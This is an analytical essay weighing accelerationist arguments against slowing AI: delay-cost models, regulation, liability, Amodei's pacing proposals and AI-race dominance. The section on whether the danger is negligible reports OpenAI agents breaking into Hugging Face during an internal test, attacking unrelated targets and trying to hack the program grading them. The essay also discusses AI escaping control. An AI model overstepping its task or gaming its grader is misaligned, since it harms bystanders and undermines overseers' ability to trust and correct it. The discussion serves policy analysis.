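Accelerationists think companies and governments should not slow AI down, even if they can. They give five reasons: delay leads to avoidable deaths, regulators know too little to help, rules protect the companies that already lead, liability law is enough, and the danger is too small to matter. The last reason matters most, because if the danger is large, the other four mostly help to decide which constraint to choose.

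### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen's phrase "a form of murder" is extreme, but economists have long made a milder version of the same argument about drug regulation. When a government holds back a good medicine, the people who die waiting for it rarely learn what could have saved them. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls them an "invisible graveyard". If AI would find cures, slowing it down would also cause deaths that go largely unnoticed.

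But a drug regulator also saves lives by keeping harmful drugs off the market. By Andreessen's standard, someone who rushes out an AI that kills people is as guilty as someone who delays one that would have cured them. To compare the two, let L be the number of lives AI would save each year once it arrives, D the years of delay and N the number of people alive. Delay costs L × D lives. If hurrying adds r to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, delay saves r × N lives on average. Delay therefore pays when

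r > L × D / N.

The table applies this to a two-year delay and a world of 8.2 billion people. The numbers of lives saved are assumptions.

| Lives AI saves per year | Deaths caused by the delay | Added risk above which delay pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 million | 0.02% |
| 5 million | 10 million | 0.12% |
| 60 million (nearly all deaths) | 120 million | 1.5% |

Even if a two-year delay meant losing five million lives a year, about eight times the number that malaria kills, it would be worth it if hurrying added more than about one chance in 800 of extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. At that estimate, the delay would be worth it if two years of work removed more than a fortieth of the risk. This calculation ignores everyone not yet born, and counting them would favour delay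 much more.

An accelerationist can fairly object that nobody can measure a risk of 0.12%. Each further year of delay has to bring its own reduction in risk, which answers the other objection, that this reasoning could justify waiting forever. If a government delays AI for two years and researchers learn nothing about safety, r is zero and the lives lost to the delay bring no benefit. If a less careful developer takes the lead in the meantime, r is negative.

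### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who studies weak links, adds wealth to the comparison in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He imagines a society that can run AI for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years the society can switch it off and keep what it has gained. It chooses T to maximise

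e^(−δT) × u(c),

which is the chance of surviving multiplied by u, the well-being that people get from the consumption c they have reached. The best time to stop is when

v(c) = g / δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. It rises as people get richer, because another holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

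If AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the society should stop using it when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the society runs AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and accepts a 33% chance of dying out. If well-being instead has a ceiling, which is another standard assumption, the society stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a risk of extinction of about 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so neither society should switch the AI on.

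In the more cautious society, well-being today is 6 units and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Its members would therefore not accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction even for infinite wealth, so they would not accept a greater risk for the 100% growth that Andreessen promises.

Jones finds that even the cautious society would accept a large gamble if AI greatly reduced mortality, because the value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra spending. Accelerationists therefore have a better case when they argue from medicine than from GDP.

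The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will die without it. If people have 40 years left on average, and would live 1,400 years once superintelligence had cured ageing, then launching it beats never launching it unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds

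1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

That figure compares building AI with giving it up for ever, which few people who want to slow it propose. The case for speed is much weaker against a delay of one year. About 0.7% of the world's people die each year, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than roughly that amount. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it in full.

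Spending on safety can also reduce the existential risk from AI without delaying its development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones found that under most of his assumptions a country should spend at least 1% of its GDP each year on reducing this risk, even if it places no value on future generations.

### What regulators can know

The founders of e/acc argue from Fisher's theorem that regulators slow progress by reducing variety. In a simple example of the theorem, half of a population has one surviving child each and the other half has three. The average number of children is 2 and the variance is 1. If children take after their parents, three quarters of the next generation belong to the more fertile type, and the average rises to 2.5. The increase, 0.5, equals the variance divided by the original average. If everyone had had two children, the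 average would have stayed at 2.

Selection of this kind works only when the rest of the population survives the failures. A hundred restaurants can try a hundred menus, because a restaurant with a bad menu closes and its rivals learn from the mistake. But if a hundred AI laboratories used different safety methods, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a way that harms everybody, the chance of at least one such failure would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The founders are therefore right that variety helps with ordinary products, but it can multiply the danger when failures are catastrophic.

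Andreessen prefers an older argument, which the economist Friedrich Hayek set out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Millions of people each know a little about what they need and what they can make. No official can collect it all, but prices convey it. For example, a shortage of tin makes tin more expensive, so people use less of it. This is a strong reason not to let officials decide which AI tools would be useful to a hospital or a law firm. It does not cover harm to outsiders, because prices don't reflect harms that nobody has to pay for.

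Ibrahim (2026), in *Half the public wants to pause AI*, applies the point about knowledge to catastrophic risk, asking why a regulator would measure it better when even AI companies struggle to do so. This is a good objection to having officials approve each model, since they would have to decide on poor evidence. It has less force against rules that make companies test their models and disclose the results. Bank examiners, for example, don't need to understand lending better than bankers do, as long as they have access to the books and no stake in the profits. Accelerationists also cannot know that the risk is small if nobody can measure it.

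### Rules that protect incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the classic American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major airline flying the main routes).

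Rules can also favour large companies without any corruption. If complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion can easily pay it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million will have to close. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants this sort of advantage over open-weight models. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports a podcast in which he objected to calling Chinese open models "tainted" by theft of intellectual property. He said that American companies build on those models and that the label would scare them away. He gave the example of Cursor, a coding start-up that trained its own system on top of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

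Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. Airline deregulation also suggests a better option than having no rules. In 1978 Congress voted to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares but kept federal safety rules for aircraft and pilots, and flying became cheaper and safer. The danger of regulatory capture is therefore a reason to keep regulators away from prices and market entry and to be suspicious of licences, but it is a poor reason to oppose inspections.

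### Liability instead of approval

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sacks's view that product liability and market pressure already restrain AI companies, and that the government therefore does not need an approval process. One advantage of this approach is that a court can examine harm that has already happened, while a regulator has to guess. Another is that a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent them.

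The European Union also relies on liability, alongside regulation. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. Under strict liability, a producer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent damage that could exceed everything it owns. Take a company worth $500 billion that runs a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $5 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $10 billion on removing the risk, although doing so would save the world ten times that much. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem in 1986. Governments could reduce it by making AI companies buy insurance, or by letting courts award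 extra damages after near misses, as the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed. But insurers can cover only so much damage, and no one could sue after human extinction.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's reply to Sacks that the country needs regulation "in addition to" liability, and that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei wants courts to hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, a softer standard than Europe's. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. For everyday harms, such as bad advice from a medical chatbot, Sacks may well be right that existing law is enough.

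### Whether the danger is negligible

Andreessen dismisses the risk of extinction partly because, he claims, AI is a tool with no will of its own. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he also calls the fear unscientific because the people who hold it offer no testable hypothesis. Verdon trusts the market to make companies build AI that behaves well, because he thinks customers will abandon AI that doesn't. He worries more about a few people controlling the technology than about the technology itself.

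The record of earlier warnings gives accelerationists some support. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, pointing out that Amodei had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release openly in 2019. OpenAI published the full model later that year, and no disaster followed.

Events in 2026 make the dismissal much harder to defend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the agents tried to hack the program that was grading them. Andreessen wanted a testable hypothesis, and safety researchers had offered one for years. They predicted that systems trained to score well would pursue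 the score in ways their developers never intended, and these agents did so.

The break-in also exposes a gap in Verdon's argument. Customers can punish a company for a product that fails them by cancelling their subscriptions, but Hugging Face was a bystander with no subscription to cancel, and the agents were not yet a product.

It is less clear how far the incident supports fears of extinction. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal. Amodei, whose own company builds such systems, worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a forecast, but the incident does show that the weakness is real and that one company's testing did not contain it. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

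Accelerationists and their critics also disagree about which mistakes people can undo. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. Andreessen would answer that bad rules last too. In his manifesto, he blames the precautionary principle for stopping the spread of nuclear power, which he considers one of the worst mistakes made in his lifetime. He is right that regulation can last a long time, but a country that built too few reactors in the 1980s can still build them now, whereas people cannot recover from extinction.

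### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes a position between e/acc and its opponents. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he agrees with Andreessen that technology has made life far better and that delaying it does harm. But he doesn't think all technology should be accelerated equally. He wants people to speed up inventions that make it easier to defend before those that make it easier to attack. He calls this d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

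His examples include vaccines, air filters that stop diseases spreading indoors, secure software, and tools that help people check what they read. He argues that where defence is easy, people can live freely without a strong ruler to protect them, as the Swiss did in their mountains. If defence becomes easy enough everywhere, no government has to watch every computer. He thus answers Andreessen's fear of a world government while taking the danger seriously.

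It is hard to separate defensive inventions from offensive ones. An AI that finds flaws in software can serve either purpose, depending on whether the software's owner or a thief runs it. Anthropic used the time from its delayed training run partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An intruder with the same tools could have looked for the same flaws. Defence also takes longer when it involves the physical world, since a laboratory may design a vaccine in days but needs months to test and distribute it. Better vaccines also do little to protect people from an AI that its own developers cannot control.

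Buterin came to accept that defences might not be ready in time. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested giving governments a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Häggström (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that by November 2026 Buterin was disputing an argument that AI companies were justified in refusing to stop on their own.

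### Amodei's call to slow down

The argument over constraint became urgent in the summer of 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies began asking for constraint in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. By July 28 it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models become more capable, without stopping development.

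On September 12 Amodei took up the phrase in his own essay. He says he changed his mind about speed because of the break-in at Hugging Face and because AI research has accelerated since the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to help build its successors. He still thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 made little sense. Models were so limited then, he writes, that using them to study alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can use them to learn how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they used an extra year or two for this work.

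His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

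Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which is meant to let outsiders verify later promises to slow down. It was the easiest of the three because a company can take it alone, without slowing anything down.

The leaders of rival companies welcomed the essay. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Musk posted that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", according to Slashdot. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman had also called for American regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

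Sacks answered within a day. If the companies wanted to slow down, he wrote, they could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence, because they were the leading developers. But in Constantin's account, he told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he questioned METR's independence. He also told reporters that "this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

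Sacks is right that no law stops a single company from slowing down, though a company that slows alone mostly just falls behind its competitors. That is why Amodei's second step requires companies to act together. But antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce. By September 21, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Congress could permit agreements on safety alone, without letting the companies discuss prices or customers.

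Huang, whose company sells the chips, rejected the slowdown itself. "Run as fast as you can," he advised at a conference on September 15. He thought new regulation was unnecessary because companies could hold back a product until they knew it was safe. But a product can be dangerous before it is released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal test, so delaying their release would not have protected anyone.

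Other critics doubted the companies' motives. The investor Michael Burry called the united front self-serving and said that warnings of danger work as hype before a company sells its shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but observes that he was asking for a slower race while winning it and preparing to take Anthropic public. Amodei compares evaluators such as METR to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's practical objection, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is that a bank listens to its supervisors because the government can punish the bank, while METR cannot punish Anthropic. Unlike Sacks, Karpf concludes that the state should do more.

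Tabarrok argued that regulatory capture explains the episode poorly, and his colleague Cowen (2026) agreed in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*. A captured regulator holds back newcomers and leaves the leaders alone, while a limit on frontier models falls first on the leading companies. Cowen explains the episode by rivalry instead. In his view, Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world would be best served if their own company won. He therefore takes their altruism as sincere, although it happens to match their interests. He hopes that their companies, Google and Meta will roughly tie.

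Cowen's account does not rule out the cartel that Sacks fears. Companies spending enormous sums to compete with each other would all save money if they agreed to slow down, whatever they believe about safety. Such an agreement would be harder to abuse in this way if its terms were public and outsiders policed it.

Some accelerationists might even gain from pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Pacing could, for example, help avoid a public backlash. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades, although rising costs had already cut orders. If an AI disaster provoked a similar reaction, development would have gone faster with a few months of caution beforehand.

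### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei turned the idea of pacing into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. The speed limit, the most specific of the five, would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The company could still study the model for safety during the wait, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

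Anthropic adopted a shorter version of this rule, a 14-day wait, as an experiment. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure that investors put on AI companies.

Each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If each new model makes research 30% faster, researchers do as much in 60 days with the old model as they would in 46 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back only about 14 days. These delays add up over several generations, but not to years.

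Two groups have estimated the total delay with versions of a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

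| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The estimates agree closely, but partly because they use the same model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as wide. Even if the actual delay were twice as long as estimated, a 60-day wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run causes a delay of only two or three days.

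These numbers also weaken the accelerationists' complaint. If AI would save five million lives a year, a delay of 126 days would lose 1.7 million lives, but it would save about as many in expectation if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 5,000. Accelerationists could still say that four months is too short to learn anything, but then they would have to argue for a longer delay or for none.

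Häggström draws the first conclusion. He assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models remain before AI escapes control, and that nobody makes any progress during the waits. On those assumptions, a 14-day wait for each generation gives humanity 84 more days. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He wants Anthropic to stop, whether or not its rivals do.

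Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years. Lifland thinks waiting periods help, but that limits on the compute that companies use for AI research would help more. Lifland wants to pause that research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China's government refused and seemed set on racing, Lifland would want development to resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing the race.

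## How the leading nation is supposed to dominate the world economy

People who believe in the AI race disagree about what the leader wins, and therefore about how much a country would lose by coming second. In the commercial version, the country whose chips and models the world uses collects the income and sets the technical standards. In the political version, it also spreads its values. In the strategic version, the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

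### Who holds which version

Sacks defines dominance in commercial terms. In June 2025 he told a conference in Washington that America would have won if, five years later, its technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute", MeriTalk reported. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI policy, said that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). According to the government's page for its *AI Action Plan*, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "set the global standards" and gain economic and security benefits. Huang wants American technology to be a global standard like the dollar, Wccftech reports.

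Andreessen prefers the political version. He ended his June 2023 essay by calling for Western AI to reach "absolute global dominance", followed by "We win, they lose", as reported by Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. He worries that China will sell other governments the means to watch and control their people. He also found that officials who disliked technology companies began to want them to succeed once he mentioned China, according to Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*.

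Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Lawfare noted that he was raising money for an investment fund based on his forecasts. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang compared a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

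Amodei makes a more hedged version of this claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get the chips, the United States and China would both have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, America and its allies would lead, at least for a time, and there was "at least the possibility" that they could make that lead last.

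The commercial and strategic versions can call for opposite policies. If the goal is market share, America should sell its chips widely, even in China, as Huang wants. But each chip sold to China helps a rival in the race to superintelligence. Amodei made this objection at the event where Krishnan spoke, and Krishnan replied that American sales take revenue from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Sacks wants both a large market share abroad and a large lead over China in compute, which is possible only if countries other than China buy enough American chips.

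### Which advantages of size AI has

A country can dominate an industry for decades if the largest producers are also the cheapest or the best. Economists call this increasing returns. Chips have more of the features that produce increasing returns than AI models do.

| Source of advantage | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Strong | Strong at the frontier, weak a year behind it |
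| Learning from experience | Strong in manufacturing | Moderate, because rivals can copy some of it |
| Network effects | Strong | Weak |
| Switching costs | High | Low |
| Power to cut off supply | High, but several countries share it | High for closed models, almost none for open-weight ones |

Fixed costs are those a company pays once, however much it sells. If training a model costs F, running it for one task costs c, and customers use it for q tasks, then

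average cost per task = F/q + c.

Suppose training costs $5 billion and each task costs 10 cents to run. A company that handles 100 billion tasks has an average cost of 15 cents per task, while a rival that handles a tenth as many has an average cost of 60 cents. But Amodei guessed in the same essay that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. If the rival is willing to stay a year behind, it would pay $1.25 billion for training, and its average cost would fall to 22.5 cents. A company that downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for training.

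Amodei answers that developers spend the savings on better models, so frontier models stay expensive. This protects the leader's income only to the extent that customers will pay for the best model instead of last year's. They probably will for drug discovery or difficult programming, but they have little reason to for sorting customer emails.

A company can also improve its product by learning from the people who use it. For example, an AI developer can train its model on a record of which suggestions programmers accept. Rivals can shorten this process through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Developers also depend less on users for tasks where a computer can check the answers. Learning from use may matter most in robotics, where training data are scarce, but that would not obviously help America. Chinese companies make up about 63% of the supply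 chain for humanoid robots, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, an American research firm.

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each buyer as more people buy it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), Huang explained that when more people own a company's chips, more developers write software for them, which makes the chips more useful and attracts more buyers. Programmers have been writing for Nvidia's platform, CUDA, for almost 20 years, and Fortune (2026) puts the company's share of the market for training chips at roughly 85%. Huang fears that if Nvidia stays out of China, developers there will build a rival platform and the rest of the world will adopt it. The mechanism is real, though Huang has an obvious interest in making this argument, since he valued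 the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

Models have little of this. A law firm's chatbot doesn't get better when another firm uses it, except through what the developer learns from both. Switching is also easy. Rhodium Group points out that changing model provider is far easier than replacing hardware and that many companies already use several models at once. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI, partly by making cheap Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers.

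Market share in models is a poor measure of who is winning. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in 2025 and American models for 31%, but developers earn little from models they give away. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15%. Either country could be ahead by Krishnan's measure, depending on what he counts. Nvidia's share of training chips is already above 80%, Sacks's target for American technology, but his target covers all compute.

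Controlling chips gives a country another kind of power, because it can refuse to sell them. But America depends on other countries to make advanced chips. Nvidia designs them, factories in Taiwan make most of them with Dutch machines, and two South Korean companies supply about 85% of the fast memory they need. China can retaliate, since it is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. Neither country dominates, because each can shut down the other's factories. In October 2025 China announced that companies anywhere in the world would need its permission to trade magnets with as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths in them. It then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

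### How much the leader could earn

The American economy produces about $31 trillion a year. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to output in the rest of the world, and American companies supply all of that AI. If they kept the 2.2% that Nordhaus estimated for past innovations, they would earn $220 billion on top of a normal return on their investment. That is less than 1% of American GDP. If they kept 29%, the share in the earlier example of an AI company whose advantage fades slowly, they would earn $2.9 trillion, or about 9%.

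A gain of 9% would be enormous and would make the leader the richest supplier, but the countries buying the AI would keep most of the benefit. To dominate the world economy, the leader would need its companies to take over the work of foreign firms as well as sell AI, for example by running accountancy or software businesses that no foreign competitor could match. That is possible if AI can replace workers. But foreign governments could keep those businesses out, as China has kept out American social networks, and they would have good reason to do so if their citizens were losing their jobs.

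A country may gain more from using AI widely than from inventing it. Huang argues this in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), saying that Europeans invented much of the technology of the last industrial revolution, but Americans took advantage of it and left Europe behind. If he is right, a country can profit most from frontier models even if another country builds better ones. China's government seems to be planning for that. It wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% of the economy by 2027, a target that Rhodium Group finds ambitious but too vague to measure.

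### Whether AI spreads the leader's values

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, expects the winner of the AI race to shape the world's politics as well as its economy. In Khosla Ventures' *AI*, an essay from around the 2024 American election, he predicts that the winner will offer "free doctors for the planet, and free tutors", which would give it enough economic and political power to "likely anoint the world's political system". In 2025 he told the interviewer Mario Nawfal that by 2030 China could easily be the country giving away the doctors and tutors and using them to spread its political philosophy, according to Awesome Capital's *Andreessen 'Cold War' Warn* (2025). In March 2026 he still expected whoever wins in AI to "win the economic race", according to Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026).

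This argument is weak because more than one country could provide near-free services. If China can afford to give every child in Kenya a tutor, so can America, and probably India or a charity. Kenya could then choose between them or use several, and would not have to adopt any provider's form of government in return. In Semafor's *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’* (2023), Khosla said that countries such as Rwanda and even Brazil could not afford their own AI. Few countries can train a frontier model, but many can now run an open-weight one.

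Horowitz sees those models as the danger. A page promoting his interview, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), describes a model's weights as "encoded values" that will shape how billions of devices interpret subjects from Tiananmen Square to free speech. The worry is reasonable, because most people will use a model as it comes, and a history tutor that leaves out a massacre gives students a false account. But a school system that downloads the model can retrain it or check its answers. A country that uses another's technology also doesn't necessarily adopt its politics. China built its internet largely on American inventions and used it to censor its citizens.

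A supplier has more influence if it can threaten to withdraw a service that people need. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its model Fable 5 days after its launch. Someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and the resulting export controls cut off every user. Rhodium Group reports that the episode made governments and companies more interested in open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. Each time the leader uses this kind of power, it gives its customers a reason to leave.

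### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Market share hardly matters in the strategic version, which concerns a country that becomes too powerful for others to resist. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the reasoning from the writings of people who hold it. It has four steps:

1. AI takes over most AI research, which sets off recursive self-improvement.
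2. The leader's AI is slightly better, so it improves faster and the gap widens.
3. The leader uses its AI to design weapons and run factories, which turns the gap into military and industrial power.
4. Rivals cannot catch up or defend themselves before the leader can disarm them or force them to stop.

The first step has begun, judging by METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but AI doesn't yet do most of the research. The second step needs more care. If capability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead, then

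leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/D).

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 64 | 8 |

The same six months can therefore mean a small advantage or an overwhelming one. Aschenbrenner relies on this when he writes that, during a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The third row uses METR's latest doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete. The figure of 3.2 is a ratio of task lengths, not of power, because handling tasks three times as long does not make an AI three times as good at winning wars.

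The follower is still six months behind. If it has the same resources and makes the same discoveries, it reaches every level of capability six months after the leader, however steep the curve is. The ratio of their capabilities can therefore grow from 1.4 to 64 while the delay stays at six months.

### What would make the dominance last

The leader has to keep improving, or else use its advantage before it disappears. Suppose its AI doubles in capability every month for a year and then reaches a limit, and a follower makes the same progress six months later. At the end of the year the leader's AI is 64 times as capable as the follower's, but after another six months the two are equal. The leader would have had about a year with far superior AI, and in that time it would have to do something the follower could not later undo.

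Alternatively, the leader could slow the follower down. If the follower has fewer chips and its capability doubles only every two months, it needs 24 months for the progress that took the leader 12. It started six months late, so it finishes 18 months late. This is why Amodei cares so much about chips. But a follower that steals the leader's model closes the gap at once. Aschenbrenner thought that American laboratories were failing to protect their secrets and were handing them to China "on a silver platter", as his chapter summaries put it (reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Article*).

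The leader also has to turn better AI into physical power. Advocates expect swarms of drones, new biological weapons, missile defences that can stop a nuclear attack, and hacking that disables an enemy's forces. Most of these need factories, and factories grow more slowly than software improves. Even if robots built more robots fast enough to double their number every year, a six-month lead would give the leader only 1.4 times as many. The ratio of 64 applies to research, and by Cotra's formula, 64 times the research labour with the same computers makes discovery only eight times as fast.

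A small version of the strategic claim has already come true in hacking, which needs no new factories. In 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on a large scale. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, complained of "one-way transparency", because Americans could now see flaws in Chinese systems that the Chinese could not. Rhodium Group expected China to have a similar model within months. Until then, America had a serious advantage in hacking, but nothing close to control over China.

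Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. China has about 600 warheads. If it launched all of them and American defences stopped 99%, six would get through. If the defences stopped 99.9% and each interception were independent, there would still be a 45% chance that at least one warhead reached its target. An American president would need great confidence in an untested system before relying on it. Aschenbrenner expects the leading nation to overcome this obstacle, with robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each missile and an advantage that is "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". That would require the industrial explosion as well as smart software.

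The leader must also be willing to act, and its rivals must fail to act first. Amadori and colleagues describe a winner that stops every other country's AI programme by threats or by force. Aschenbrenner hopes that America will instead offer China a share of the benefits once China sees that it has lost. But he also fears a last-ditch attack by a country that sees defeat coming. That fear makes sense on his own premises, because if superintelligence would let one country disarm the rest, the others have strong reason to sabotage it before it is finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect such sabotage, so they argue against an American rush to build superintelligence. The United States was in a similar position from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to prevent the Soviet Union from building its own.

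Even if all of this worked in the leading nation's favor, the nation itself might not be the winner. Private companies are building the most capable models, so a decisive advantage would first belong to a company, or to whichever officials took control of it. Amadori and colleagues also doubt that the winning state could be sure of remaining stable, and a country would gain very little from winning if its government or constitution did not survive.

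### Whether the winner could control its own AI

Amadori and colleagues sort opinion about AI into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine is the strategic version of the race claim. According to the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of superintelligence, which will kill or permanently disempower them. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will do many or most human jobs but will not overturn the balance of power or end civilisation. Amadori and colleagues admit that the categories overlap and that many experts hedge between them. Amodei, for example, wants democracies to gain a lasting lead and also fears losing control of AI. Andrea Miotti, one of the paper's four authors, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

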